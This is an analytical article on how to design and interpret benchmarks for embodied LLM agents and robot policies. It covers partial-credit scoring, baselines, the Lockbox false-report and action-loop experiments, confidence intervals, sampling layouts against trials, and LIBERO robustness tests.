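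For each task, the model carries its notes, code and reusable skills from the five practice episodes into ten scored ones. The room, lighting, layout and details such as the melody or the chess position are all new in the scored episodes. Each scored episode starts from a fresh copy of the same files, so the model can't carry lessons from one to the next. The ten episodes are not independent tests of the model, because a single useful or wrong note can affect the results of all of them.

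A full success scores 100 points and an unfinished task scores less. The overall score is the average over the ten tasks. The last two columns follow from the published scores:

| Model | Full successes (of 100) | Score | Points from partial credit | Average credit per failed episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 | 10.0 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 | 14.5 | 25 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 | 12.7 | 22 |

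Partial credit narrows Astra's lead over Fable from 18 points to 13.5 but widens Fable's lead over Sol from 2 points to 3.8. To see why, let $p$ be a model's success rate and $q$ its average credit for a failed episode, as a share of full marks. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$p + (1-p)\,q.$$

If two models have the same $q$, partial credit multiplies the gap between them by $1-q$. Astra and Fable both earned about a quarter of the marks when they failed, so the gap between them shrank by about a quarter. Fable and Sol succeeded almost equally often, but Fable got further when it failed, which accounts for most of its lead over Sol. That lead therefore depends heavily on how many points Artificial Analysis assigned to each part of a task.

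No model could reliably load the dishwasher, and only five dishes ended up in the rack across 90 episodes (ten for each of nine models). No model finished a laundry episode with any items in the machine. Every model completed the navigation task every time. Astra also succeeded in every piano, abacus and conveyor episode, so those three tasks and navigation account for 40 of its 61 successes.

The choice of tasks also affects the gaps between models. Navigation and laundry each had the same result for every model, so they can't separate the models by success rate. Without them, Astra would have 51 successes out of 80 and Fable 33, and the gap would grow from 18 percentage points to 22.5. The laundry task is still worth keeping because a later model may be able to do it.

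### What to compare the score with

A score of 71.0 doesn't mean that Astra is 71% as good as a person. It ranks Astra above the other models, but any broader claim needs another reference point:

| Reference point | Claim that it can support |
|---|---|
| Random actions | The model does better than chance |
| A solver that knows the whole scene | The task is possible, and this is how few steps it needs |
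| A hand-written program | The language model adds something to conventional programming |
| A specialised robot policy | A general model can replace one trained for robots |
| Human participants | The model does better or worse than these people under these conditions |

A random agent is a useful baseline for multiple-choice tasks and short episodes. It would almost never succeed at a task like loading a dishwasher, so beating it there means little.

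A hand-written program is a tougher comparison, but its strength depends on the programmer. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with conventional control software on a physical two-armed robot in October 2026. On the harder of two object-selection tests, Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts and the conventional software in 30%. This is good evidence that Astra beat that particular software, but a robotics engineer with more time might have written better software. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* reports a closer result in simulation. CaP-Agent0, an agent from the CaP-X project that writes its own robot programs, matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks.

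Comparing a model with a specialised policy helps anyone choosing between the two, but a relative measure can make progress look larger than it is. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks systems by their odds of beating π0, an older VLA. In November 2026, language models held the top two places, ahead of every dedicated robot policy, and the best system's relative capability had risen more than ninefold in three months. Over the same period, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time also rose quickly, from 25% to 43%, but most tasks remained below that level.

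The comparison can also favour the policy if it has trained on the benchmark's scenes, or favour the language model if it gets an hour for a task that the policy does in a minute. The designer should state what training each had and how much time each was given.

### Human participants

Human results mean little without a description of who took part and what they had to do. In Project Fetch, the robot-dog experiment from August 2025, Ilie and colleagues divided eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams. When Anthropic later repeated the experiment without human help, Claude Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the fastest team on all the tasks that people had completed. This supports the claim that Claude can program a robot dog much faster than a few capable non-experts. It doesn't show that Claude would beat a robotics engineer, or someone steering the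 dog with a remote control. Claude still struggled to move the beach ball precisely, which was the "fetching" part of the experiment.

The unit of comparison also matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels in these turn-based games, which have no robot or simulated body. This supports the claim that Astra uses actions more efficiently than a typical participant, but it doesn't show that Astra is faster or cheaper, and one of its runs cost $19,000.

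Some designers use a strategy modelled on how people solve a task, as in the Lockbox experiments. This is still a scripted baseline. The programmer decides which parts of human behaviour to copy and usually leaves out slips, forgotten steps and changes of mind. The program may also receive the exact state of the scene, while a person would have to look. A single strategy also doesn't show how much people differ from one another.

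Such a program follows one particular rule, so a model that beats it may still do worse than most people, who can abandon a rule when it isn't working. To compare a model with people, the designer has to recruit participants, give them the same images, commands and budget on the same layouts, and score their episodes the same way.

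## Finding out what a score measures: the Lockbox experiments

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent worked out how the task operates or tried enough different things for one of them to work. Researchers can investigate this by changing what the agent sees while keeping the task the same. Zenkri and Brock (2026) did this in *Probing Embodied LLMs* with a mechanical puzzle called the Lockbox. Their model solved it fastest from ordinary colour images and slowest from an exact description of the puzzle's state. In a simulator, another model succeeded far more often when it was given false reports.

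### The puzzle and the robot

The Lockbox is a wooden panel with four moving parts, called joints, two of which slide and two of which rotate. Each joint has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The goal is to move the leftmost rotating joint. The agent doesn't know which joints block which, so it has to find out by trying them.

The model only names a joint. A robot arm with a soft hand then tries to move that joint, using a force sensor to detect whether it moves. The arm returns to its starting position before the next choice so that the camera always photographs the panel from the same place. Existing software controls the arm, so the test mostly measures choosing joints and interpreting the results, not planning a grasp.

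The model was OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024. It learned about the state of the puzzle through one of three observation channels:

- colour images, which it had to compare to tell whether a joint had moved
- colour images with an added depth channel
- the exact state, written out as a list of the joints and their positions

The instructions differed only in how they described the observations. Every episode began with the joints in the same positions and counted as a failure if the target joint had not moved within 20 actions. Zenkri and Brock ran ten episodes per channel because o1's answers always involve some randomness.

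The Lockbox experiments also included a scripted strategy based on data about how people approach similar puzzles. It received the exact state and worked out the dependencies by trial and error.

### Equal success at different speeds

o1 solved the puzzle in 80% of episodes with every channel. With colour images it reached that rate by step 11, and with the exact state by step 15. Depth images mostly fell in between. The human-inspired strategy reached 80% by step 9 and eventually solved every episode.

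Zenkri and Brock also counted how often o1 misjudged whether a joint had moved. On average, it was wrong at 21.7% of steps with colour images, 26.8% with depth images and 4.9% with the exact state. It made at least one such mistake in every episode with images, but still solved eight out of ten. The six mistakes with the exact state can't be errors of vision, because o1 was given the joint's position as text.

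The difference in speed is weak evidence that better information hurts. With ten episodes, the success rate reaches 80% at the eighth success, so "step 11" and "step 15" are each the length of a single episode. Colour images were also ahead at most other points on the curve, which strengthens the evidence a little, but those points come from the same ten episodes. The equal final rates are uncertain too, because 8 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 94%.

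If misreadings helped o1, it should have done best with depth images, which it misread most often. Zenkri and Brock say they don't know why depth slowed the model down, but suggest it may have drawn attention to irrelevant features. Colour images might also have helped in an ordinary way, such as by showing how the parts fit together.

The scripted strategy received the same exact state information as o1 and was faster than o1 with any channel. Exact information is therefore useful for solving the Lockbox, and if it slowed o1 down, the cause was how o1 used it.

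### False reports in a simulator

Zenkri and Brock suspected that misreadings helped by adding randomness to the model's estimate of the puzzle's state. To test this, they built a text-only simulation of the Lockbox with the same number of joints and the same locking structure. After each action, the simulator had a fixed probability of reporting the opposite of what had happened. If a joint was stuck, for example, the model might read that it had moved. The false report did not change the puzzle itself.

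They tried seven probabilities of a false report, from 0% to 60% in steps of ten percentage points, with 30 episodes each, or 210 in total. To save money, they used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. With accurate reports, it solved 23.3% of episodes. Success peaked at about 2.85 times that rate when 40% of reports were false, then fell.

This is an increase from 7 to about 20 episodes out of 30. A gap that large would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time, or about 1% after allowing for the choice of 40% as the best of six noise levels. The simulated effect is therefore much better established than the difference in speed on the robot.

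But it doesn't explain what happened on the robot, because the model changed along with the setting. Given the exact state, o1 solved 80% of its episodes and GPT-4o solved 23%. GPT-4o had far more room to improve, and it may have been failing for reasons that didn't apply to o1. Zenkri and Brock acknowledge this and describe the simulation as evidence for a plausible mechanism. Running o1 in the simulator with 0% and 40% false reports would have shown whether it responds the same way.

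The false reports also differ from real misreadings. The simulator chose them at random, whereas a model that misjudges a picture may make the same mistake every time it sees that joint, which would add little randomness.

### Action loops

Zenkri and Brock noticed that the model often repeated a sequence of actions, such as slider A, slider B, slider C, and ran out of steps as a result. They define an action loop as any sequence of three or more actions that appears at least twice in an episode. A program finds the set of loops that covers as much of the episode as possible without overlapping. In the episode A-B-C-D-A-B-C-B, for instance, A-B-C is a loop, and its two appearances cover six of the eight actions.

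The probability of looping was about 80% with accurate reports. It was lowest when 40% of reports were false, about 26% below its starting level, and then rose again. Looping was negatively correlated with success (−0.69). Zenkri and Brock suggest that accurate reports sustain loops because a stuck joint leaves the description of the puzzle unchanged, so the model receives the same text and makes the same choice.

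This is plausible, but nobody controlled the loops. The false reports could have reduced looping and raised success in separate ways. For example, a false report that a joint had moved might make the model try the next joint sooner, which could help even in an episode with no loop.

Episode length may also explain part of the correlation. A failed episode always has 20 actions, while a successful one may end after eight, leaving less time for repetition. Because there are only four joints, the effect can be large. By a rough calculation, an agent that picks joints at random repeats some sequence of three joints in about 80% of 20-action episodes but only about 8% of eight-action ones. Comparing only the first eight actions of every episode would remove most of this problem.

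The definition also counts sensible repetition as a loop. Suppose an agent tries joints A, B and C, finds them all stuck, and then moves D. Trying A, B and C again makes sense, because moving D may have freed one of them. A stricter measure would count only repeated attempts to move a stuck joint when every other joint is where it was the last time. In a deterministic puzzle with accurate reports, an agent can learn nothing from such an attempt.

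Other researchers have found similar correlations. *TIDE* (2026) reports that four models improved less over an episode on tasks where they looped more. It concludes that avoiding loops is necessary but not sufficient for improvement, though a correlation can't show that it is necessary.

Whether an agent recovers from a loop also matters. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), models try to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped in 73% of the medium-difficulty tasks, so a count of loops alone would not distinguish them, but Kimi K2's recovery rate was 29% and Llama's was 17%.

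### How much a 40% false-report rate leaves to learn

If moving and not moving are equally likely, an accurate report of the result gives the agent one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. When a share $p$ of reports is false, each report gives

$$I(p) = 1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits. For the values in the experiment, this comes to:

| False reports | Information per report (bits) |
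|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.12 |
| 40% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |

When 50% of reports are wrong, a report carries no information. At 60%, reports are informative again, but only to an agent that realizes it should believe the opposite of what it reads.

At 40%, where GPT-4o did best, all 20 reports together contain at most 0.6 bits. If the other three joints had to move in a particular order, there would be six possible orders, and identifying the right one would take 2.6 bits. GPT-4o could hardly have learned how the puzzle worked from these reports, yet it solved about two-thirds of the episodes. (The calculation assumes that later descriptions don't correct a false report. If the model could see the joint's true position a step later, it had more to go on.)

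So the higher score probably doesn't measure better inference. The model may have been acting almost blindly and succeeding because the puzzle is small. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) describes random exploration as noise in an agent's behaviour that lets it stumble on new information. On a panel with only four joints, random actions can bring an agent much closer to a solution.

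How often random choices open a lock depends on its mechanism. Suppose an invented lock has four joints that must move in a fixed order. An agent that picks joints at random opens it within 20 actions 77% of the time if a joint stays put once it has moved. The rate drops to 33% if picking the joint that moved last moves it back and every other wrong choice does nothing. Both rates are higher than GPT-4o's 23% with accurate reports, but only the 77% is higher than its best result with false reports.

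The real Lockbox may be harder or easier than either version, so the experiment needs a random-action baseline. If random actions open the simulated Lockbox two-thirds of the time, the false reports only stopped GPT-4o from doing worse than chance. If random actions succeed only 10% of the time, GPT-4o was still doing something useful with 40% of its reports false, and the result is more puzzling.

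### Breaking loops directly

To find out whether loops cause failure, a researcher has to prevent them while keeping the observations accurate. Two later studies did this on other tasks, and their results differ.

In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked with Jev, a fast decision model that scores the available actions without first reasoning in words. Their software detected when Jev was about to take an action for the third time in the same observed state. This is a better criterion than Zenkri and Brock's because it allows an agent to repeat an action once the observed state has changed. One version substituted Jev's next-best action, another hid the repeated action and had Jev choose again, and a third let a language model take over for up to two actions.

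All the tasks were text games with a limit of 100 actions, and the success rates in percent were:

| Condition | ALFWorld households | MapReader navigation | TextWorld cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6 | 39.0 | 54.0 |
| Next-best action | 88.8 | 62.0 | 66.0 |
| Ask again | 82.8 | 62.0 | 66.0 |
| Brief help from a language model (average of seven) | 98.6 | 99.1 | 84.1 |

Blocking repeats raised success on every task, so some of Jev's failures resulted from looping. But in MapReader, blocking repeats closed less than half of the gap between Jev alone and Jev with help. An agent that can't repeat itself still has to find a good alternative. The cooking games had the lowest success rate even with help, and they include actions that the agent can't undo.

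In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) got a different result with small language models. The study first measured how likely six models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, were to repeat a failed software command. Among four possible commands, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the model read the error message. Most of this effect came from the command's text being in the history, since 83% of the effect remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message.

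This could explain loops, but not why o1 would do worse with the exact state than with images, since o1 named joints with every channel. It may not apply to o1 at all, because the effect was weaker in the larger models Gumaan tested, and Gumaan warns against extrapolating to much bigger ones.

Gumaan then let one of the small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 office tasks with up to six steps each, and changed how the harness dealt with failed commands:

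| What the harness did | Failed commands that repeated an earlier one | Episodes ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the command and error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failures | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaced the command with a short description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Made it impossible to write the same command | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Deleted the failed attempt from the history | 80% | 67% | 33% |

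Making repetition impossible more than halved the loops, but the model solved no more tasks. It had other problems that saving steps didn't fix, such as writing ordinary sentences where the software expected a command. The model solved four more tasks when it was told not to repeat itself, although the fall in repeated commands was small enough to be chance. These figures are imprecise because there were only 24 tasks, but they show that the number of loops and the success rate don't have to change together.

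Deleting the failed attempt made looping much worse. The model was then in exactly the situation that had produced the mistake, and since this test involved no randomness, it made the mistake again.

Gumaan cites the Lockbox study as having traced the improvement to fewer loops, a stronger claim than Zenkri and Brock's findings support. It is still unclear whether loops caused GPT-4o's failures, as they partly did for Jev, or were a symptom of a model that can't identify what to try next.

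### A newer puzzle with hidden locks

Zenkri and Brock tested only one layout of the real Lockbox and models from only one provider. They cite their companion paper, which used varied layouts in simulation, as preliminary evidence that the findings aren't specific to that layout. The closest later experiment by other researchers is the Puzzle Box task in *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, October 2026).

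The Puzzle Box is a simulated wooden box on a kitchen counter. A chain of four to six sliding bolts locks its lid, and each bolt may block another. The agent has to open the box, take out the object inside, stand it in a tray and press a button to finish. It controls the robot's arm directly from camera images and gets 200 decisions. Kitchens and bolt arrangements vary between episodes. In some episodes the agent can see how the bolts block one another, but in others a cover hides this, so the agent has to pull the bolts and watch what moves.

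On boxes with four or five bolts, the results were:

| Model | Success, locks visible | Success, locks covered | Average decisions, visible | Average decisions, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.4% | 96.4% | 85 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.4% | 36.8% | 94 | 176 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72.2% | 60.1% | 106 | 150 |

With the locks visible, Astra and Opus had the same score. Designers of a benchmark with only that version might have concluded that both could solve mechanical puzzles. When a cover hid the locks, only Astra could reliably discover the order by experiment, and it needed about 40% more decisions. The shared score therefore reflected reading the mechanism and moving the parts.

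Liu and colleagues also found that in 12 of 26 failed attempts, Opus pulled a blocked bolt at least three times without changing its plan. Repeating useless actions is therefore not limited to models from 2024. With the cover on, Opus used an average of 176 of its 200 decisions, so some of its failed attempts might have succeeded with a larger budget.

Less information made two of the three models do worse here, but it seemed to help in the Lockbox. The experiments withheld different things, so the results don't contradict each other. The cover hides which bolt blocks which, but the agent can still see accurately whether a bolt has moved. In the Lockbox, the dependencies were always hidden, and the channels differed in how reliably the agent could tell what its last action had done. A direct replication would give current models false reports about the bolts.

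### Designing a controlled change

The method is useful even though the Lockbox results leave much unsettled. A researcher changes one thing about the agent's situation while keeping the task the same, predicts what should happen under each explanation, and measures both the agent's behaviour and its success. EmbodiedLab did something similar by letting software take over parts of the experiments.

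Changing only one variable is hard. Replacing images with text removes vision errors, but it also removes clues about the mechanism and makes successive observations look more alike. The false reports were a cleaner change because they varied only the text's accuracy and kept its format, though this advantage was partly lost when the model changed too.

The prediction should come before the experiment, and it should be one that a rival explanation doesn't share. "False reports will raise success" doesn't separate loops from luck, since both explanations predict it. These conditions, all on the same simulated Lockbox with the same model and the same 20 steps, would separate them better:

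| Condition | What the result would mean |
|---|---|
| Accurate reports | The starting point |
| 40% false reports | Whether the original effect appears again |
| Joints chosen at random, no model | How much of any score luck can account for |
| Accurate reports, but the harness refuses repeated attempts on a stuck joint | If success rises as much as with false reports, loops probably explain the effect |
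| Accurate reports, but the harness replaces some of the model's choices with random ones | If success rises, disrupting the model's habits is enough, and the reports needn't be false |

The harness should refuse an attempt only if no joint has moved since that attempt last failed. It also has to count refusals towards the 20 steps the same way in every episode.

A benchmark can measure much more of an agent's behaviour than loops. A simulator contains the hidden answer and the rules, so it can compute what an agent could have concluded from its observations so far. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this to separate lucky guesses from justified answers. In one of its tasks, an agent lifts cups to find a hidden object. If two cups remain, naming the right one is still a guess, but a score based on the final answer gives it full marks.

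In a set of hidden-object games, three vision-language models gave between 64% and 97% of their answers before they had enough evidence. Training the models to wait made them more accurate. By the same measure, this was because they had sufficient evidence in more episodes (51% instead of 8% on one benchmark). Given the same evidence, their answers were no better than before.

The same bookkeeping would work for the Lockbox. A program could list every pattern of dependencies the puzzle might have and cross out those that each accurate report rules out. Then, at every step, it could check whether the agent's next choice would move the puzzle towards a solution, help distinguish the remaining patterns, or do neither. An agent that understands the puzzle should make few choices that do neither, and their number should fall as reports accumulate. An agent that succeeds by luck would keep making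 them until the target joint happened to move.

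## Using enough layouts and trials

Every episode on the physical Lockbox used the same panel, so o1's 80% success rate estimates only how reliably it solves that panel. The rate is weak evidence of how o1 would do on a panel whose joints block one another differently, and more trials on the same panel wouldn't change that.

Zenkri and Brock acknowledge this limit and call for a systematic study of visual variation on real hardware. The simulated tests in their companion paper varied the visual layout and gave results in the same direction as the Lockbox results. They only partly address the limit, because panels that look different can still work the same way, and visual variation doesn't show what would happen with a different mechanism.

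### How much ten trials can show

Even for a single layout, ten trials give only a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. If $\hat p$ is the observed success rate in $n$ trials and $z = 1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

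For 8 successes in 10 trials this comes to $(0.992 \pm 0.314)/1.384$, or about 49% to 94%. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 55% to 105%, which includes impossible success rates above 100%.

More trials narrow the interval slowly. With an observed rate of 80%, the limits are:

| Trials | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% |
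| 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 76% to 84% |

Comparing two models takes more trials than many people expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 80 independent episodes per model. For a difference between 75% and 80%, the researcher needs about 1,100 per model.

### Why more layouts beat more trials

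These intervals assume that the episodes are independent draws from whatever the benchmark is meant to represent. A hundred episodes in one kitchen don't meet that assumption if the benchmark is meant to represent kitchens in general, because an easy kitchen makes all hundred episodes easier.

Suppose a benchmark has $L$ layouts, chosen at random from all the layouts of interest, with $m$ trials in each. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the true success rate between layouts, and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance of a single trial within a layout. The variance of the overall average is then

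$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{L} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Lm}.$$

Extra trials shrink only the second term, while extra layouts shrink both.

Take an agent with a mean success rate of 0.6 and a between-layout standard deviation of 0.25, so that it does very well in some layouts and badly in others. The variance of a single trial, including the choice of layout, is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Subtracting $\sigma_b^2 = 0.0625$ leaves $\sigma_w^2 = 0.1775$. Here are five ways to spend 100 episodes:

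| Layouts | Trials in each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |

If the true average is 60%, the measured rate could easily be 35% or 85% with one layout, but would usually fall between 53% and 67% with 20 layouts.

One trial in each of 100 layouts gives the most precise average, but it can't distinguish an agent that solves 60% of layouts every time from one that solves every layout 60% of the time. Repeated trials can. They also make sense when layouts are expensive. If setting up a layout costs $c_L$ and running a trial costs $c_t$, the most precise design for a fixed total cost has

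$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_L}{c_t} \cdot \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

trials per layout. In the example, if a new layout costs as much as ten trials, this comes to about five trials in each.

Pooling all the episodes into one Wilson interval overstates the precision. For 20 layouts with five trials each, the pooled calculation gives a standard error of 0.05 instead of 0.07. Dividing the standard deviation of the per-layout success rates by $\sqrt{L}$ corrects this.

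Models being compared should face the same layouts, so that none gets an easier set by luck. In *CaPtain*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested a small model that controls a robot arm by writing code. They ran it on the same 240 LIBERO episodes before and after reinforcement learning, and its success rate rose from 55.4% to 73.8%. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the episodes where one version succeeded and the other failed. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a million times. However, the test treats the episodes as independent, and episodes of the same task may not be.

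A paired comparison still needs more than one layout, because the difference between channels can vary from layout to layout. The Lockbox comparison between colour images and the exact state was paired, since every channel used the same panel. But images may help more on a panel whose parts show how they fit together than on one where a cover hides them, and a study with one layout can't estimate how much the difference varies.

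### How benchmarks vary their scenes

PRISM has 60 tasks in each of five apartments, which have four to eight rooms. Lim and colleagues argue that no single apartment drives their results, because GPT-5.2's overall success rate was between 78.2% and 85.2% in all five, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. With 60 tasks per apartment, chance alone would typically produce a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the scores show no sign that the choice of apartment mattered. But five apartments are too few to rule out a real effect of several points.

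The order of difficulty was also less consistent across apartments than Lim and colleagues state. They report that GPT-5.2 did best on explicit instructions, next best on long tasks and worst on vague requests in every apartment, but their figures show this order in only three. In Apartment 3 it did better on vague requests than on long tasks (83.3% against 75.0%), and in Apartment 5 explicit instructions and long tasks tied. Such exceptions are to be expected because some of these figures are based on about 18 tasks.

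They kept to five apartments partly because of cost, since GPT-5.2 used about 127,000 tokens on an average long task. But the token cost depends on the number of episodes, so 30 apartments with ten tasks each would use roughly as many tokens as five with 60 each. The extra expense would come from building 25 more apartments and checking their tasks.

Software can generate some of these layouts. *CleanUpBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 hand-designed scenes for a simulated cleaning robot with a generator that varies room shape, the amount of clutter and the position of the rubbish. The designed scenes fall into five categories, such as narrow corridors and rooms with moving obstacles. Li and colleagues tested ten conventional and trained controllers, none of them a language model. The best completed 72% of its work in sparse rooms and 55% in cluttered ones, a difference that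 testing in a single scene would miss. They intended a generated scene as the test of generalization but give no scores for it.

*ManiTaskGen* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates tasks automatically instead. It lists every movable object in a scene and every free space where the object would fit, then turns each possible move, or pair of moves, into an instruction. It also fills in templates for open-ended requests such as clearing a table. This produced 39,871 tasks from three scenes. ALFRED has fewer tasks (25,743) but 120 scenes. For a claim about unfamiliar homes, $L$ is 3 for ManiTaskGen and 120 for ALFRED, and having more tasks can't make up for having fewer scenes.

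Automatically generated tasks also need checking, because impossible ones lower every agent's score. Human reviewers judged 94.0% of ManiTaskGen's specific instructions and 86.5% of its open-ended ones to be feasible. When GPT-4o generated the tasks from pictures and a list of objects, the figures were only 29.4% and 21.1%.

### What happens when the scene changes

LIBERO provides the clearest evidence that layouts matter. Its test scenes have the same objects, instructions and surroundings as its training scenes, with only tiny shifts in position. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes to the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the task and the surroundings. Three VLAs that had scored above 90% on the standard tests fell to nearly zero in most cases when objects moved or the task changed. The highest exception was π0.5, which scored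 38% on the Goal suite with objects in new positions, while OpenVLA and π0 scored zero.

Zhou and colleagues also moved an object a little at a time. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding beyond a displacement of about 0.2 units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4. Measuring success at each displacement is more useful than reporting a single score because it shows how far from the training layout a policy still works. In some trials the robot reached for the object's old position, even when the object was gone.

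*LIBERO-Plus* reports smaller drops from a wider range of changes. The success rates in percent for two VLAs were:

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Background textures | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 |

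The changes aren't equally severe across rows. Some of the camera changes doubled the camera's distance from the scene, which few people would call small. The layout row also combines two tests. Adding unrelated objects to the table hardly affected several models, including π0, but moving the target object lowered their scores a lot.

The size of the change matters as much as its kind, so LIBERO-Plus sorts its 10,030 variants into five levels of difficulty. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports one trial on each variant, with success rates of 80.4% at the easiest level and 53.3% at the hardest. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the LIBERO-PRO protocol, with 20 trials on each of 40 tasks for each kind of change. The one-trial design covers far more scenes, but they aren't 10,030 independent layouts because all the variants come from the same 40 tasks.

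*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) added changes that happen during an episode, such as moving the place where the robot has to put an object. This tests the closed loop directly, because the agent has to notice the change and respond. A policy called LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the destination moved before the start and 29.2% when it moved partway through. Camera changes had the opposite effect, with 6.3% success when the camera changed before the start and 60.8% when it changed partway through. A test with changes only at the start can't predict either mid-episode result.

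Changes during the episode also affected the rankings. FastWAM beat π0.5 on the unchanged tasks (97.8% against 93.3%) but lost to it when there were changes (70.1% against 73.8%).

In the same study, five policies scored between 70% and 99% on each of two changes separately, but only 9% to 13% on both at once. This may be a real weakness, but the scores are suspiciously similar. The test has eight tasks, so a policy that always solved one and never solved the others would score 12.5%, and five quite different policies all scored close to that. Perhaps the combination made most of the tasks impossible. Running a solver on the combined scenes would show whether the tasks can still be solved.

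Success rates can also miss the effect of a change. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) reports that changed inputs altered how VLAs moved even in episodes they completed. Designers can detect this by recording the number of steps and the path taken.

### Which variation supports which claim

A benchmark with a hundred layouts can still support only a narrow claim if all of them differ in the same way.

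| What varies | Example | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Two bowls swap places | The agent looks for objects instead of repeating a learned movement |
| Appearance | New lighting, colours or camera angle | The agent recognises a scene that looks different |
| Mechanism | Different joints block one another | The agent can work out how an unfamiliar device operates |
| Goal | The instruction names another object in the same scene | The agent does what it is asked |

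π0.5 shows why these need separate scores. In the results that Fan and colleagues collected from several studies, it scored 96.9% on standard LIBERO and 84.4% on LIBERO-Plus, where most of the changes affect appearance, the camera or the robot's starting pose. On the LIBERO-PRO tests of position and goal it scored 10.8%. Someone who had run only LIBERO-Plus could have called it robust.

In LIBERO-PRO, the position test swaps objects but keeps the instruction, so the agent has to find the named object in a new place, while the goal test keeps the scene but changes the instruction to name a different object (*APT*, 2026). Rewording the instruction is a weaker test of language than either, because a policy that ignores its instructions will pass. A high score after rewording is informative only if the agent also changes its behaviour when the goal changes.

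General language models do much better on LIBERO-PRO. Fan and colleagues cite 94.0% for GPT-6 Astra writing code, and their own small model, which never saw a LIBERO demonstration, scored 68.6% on the position and goal tests. The 2025 collapses therefore apply to policies that learned from demonstrations in those scenes, and LIBERO-PRO is now close to solved for the best agents. The comparison isn't exact, since some of the code-writing agents had longer budgets or used information from the simulator.

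Fan and colleagues also report the share of each system's LIBERO score that it keeps on LIBERO-Plus. Their model keeps 90% and π0.5 keeps 87%, although π0.5 scores higher on LIBERO-Plus (84.4% against 66.1%). A ratio like this favours systems with lower LIBERO scores, so it should appear next to the success rates.

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus don't vary the mechanism, so they can't fill the gap left by the Lockbox study. The Puzzle Box in RoboQuest comes closer, because its bolts block one another differently from episode to episode. Varying the mechanism would be easy in the simulated Lockbox. Four joints with two positions each have only 16 possible states, so a program could generate many locking patterns, discard the unsolvable ones and find the shortest solution to each of the rest. The results would still apply only to Lockboxes with four joints, so a claim about mechanical puzzles in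 general would require testing other puzzles.

### Held-out layouts and tuning to a public set

A held-out layout is one that nobody used while training or adjusting the agent. Without held-out layouts, a high score may reflect practice on the same layouts, so AA-Robotics-Sim uses new scenes for its scored episodes.

Training on a public set of changes can raise a policy's score on that set without making it more robust to other changes. *LIBERO-Plus* reports that one version of OpenVLA-OFT improved from 67.9% to 79.5% after training on more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes. Its score when the camera changed rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. A year later, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested the LIBERO-Plus-trained model on a different set of changes, made before the task began. It scored 59.2%, while two versions without that training scored 58.9% and 59.3%. On the Goal suite, all three scored zero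 when the camera changed.

*AgenticRoboRL* (2026) handles this sensibly by marking which systems in its comparison had trained on LIBERO-Plus and naming the best result among the others.

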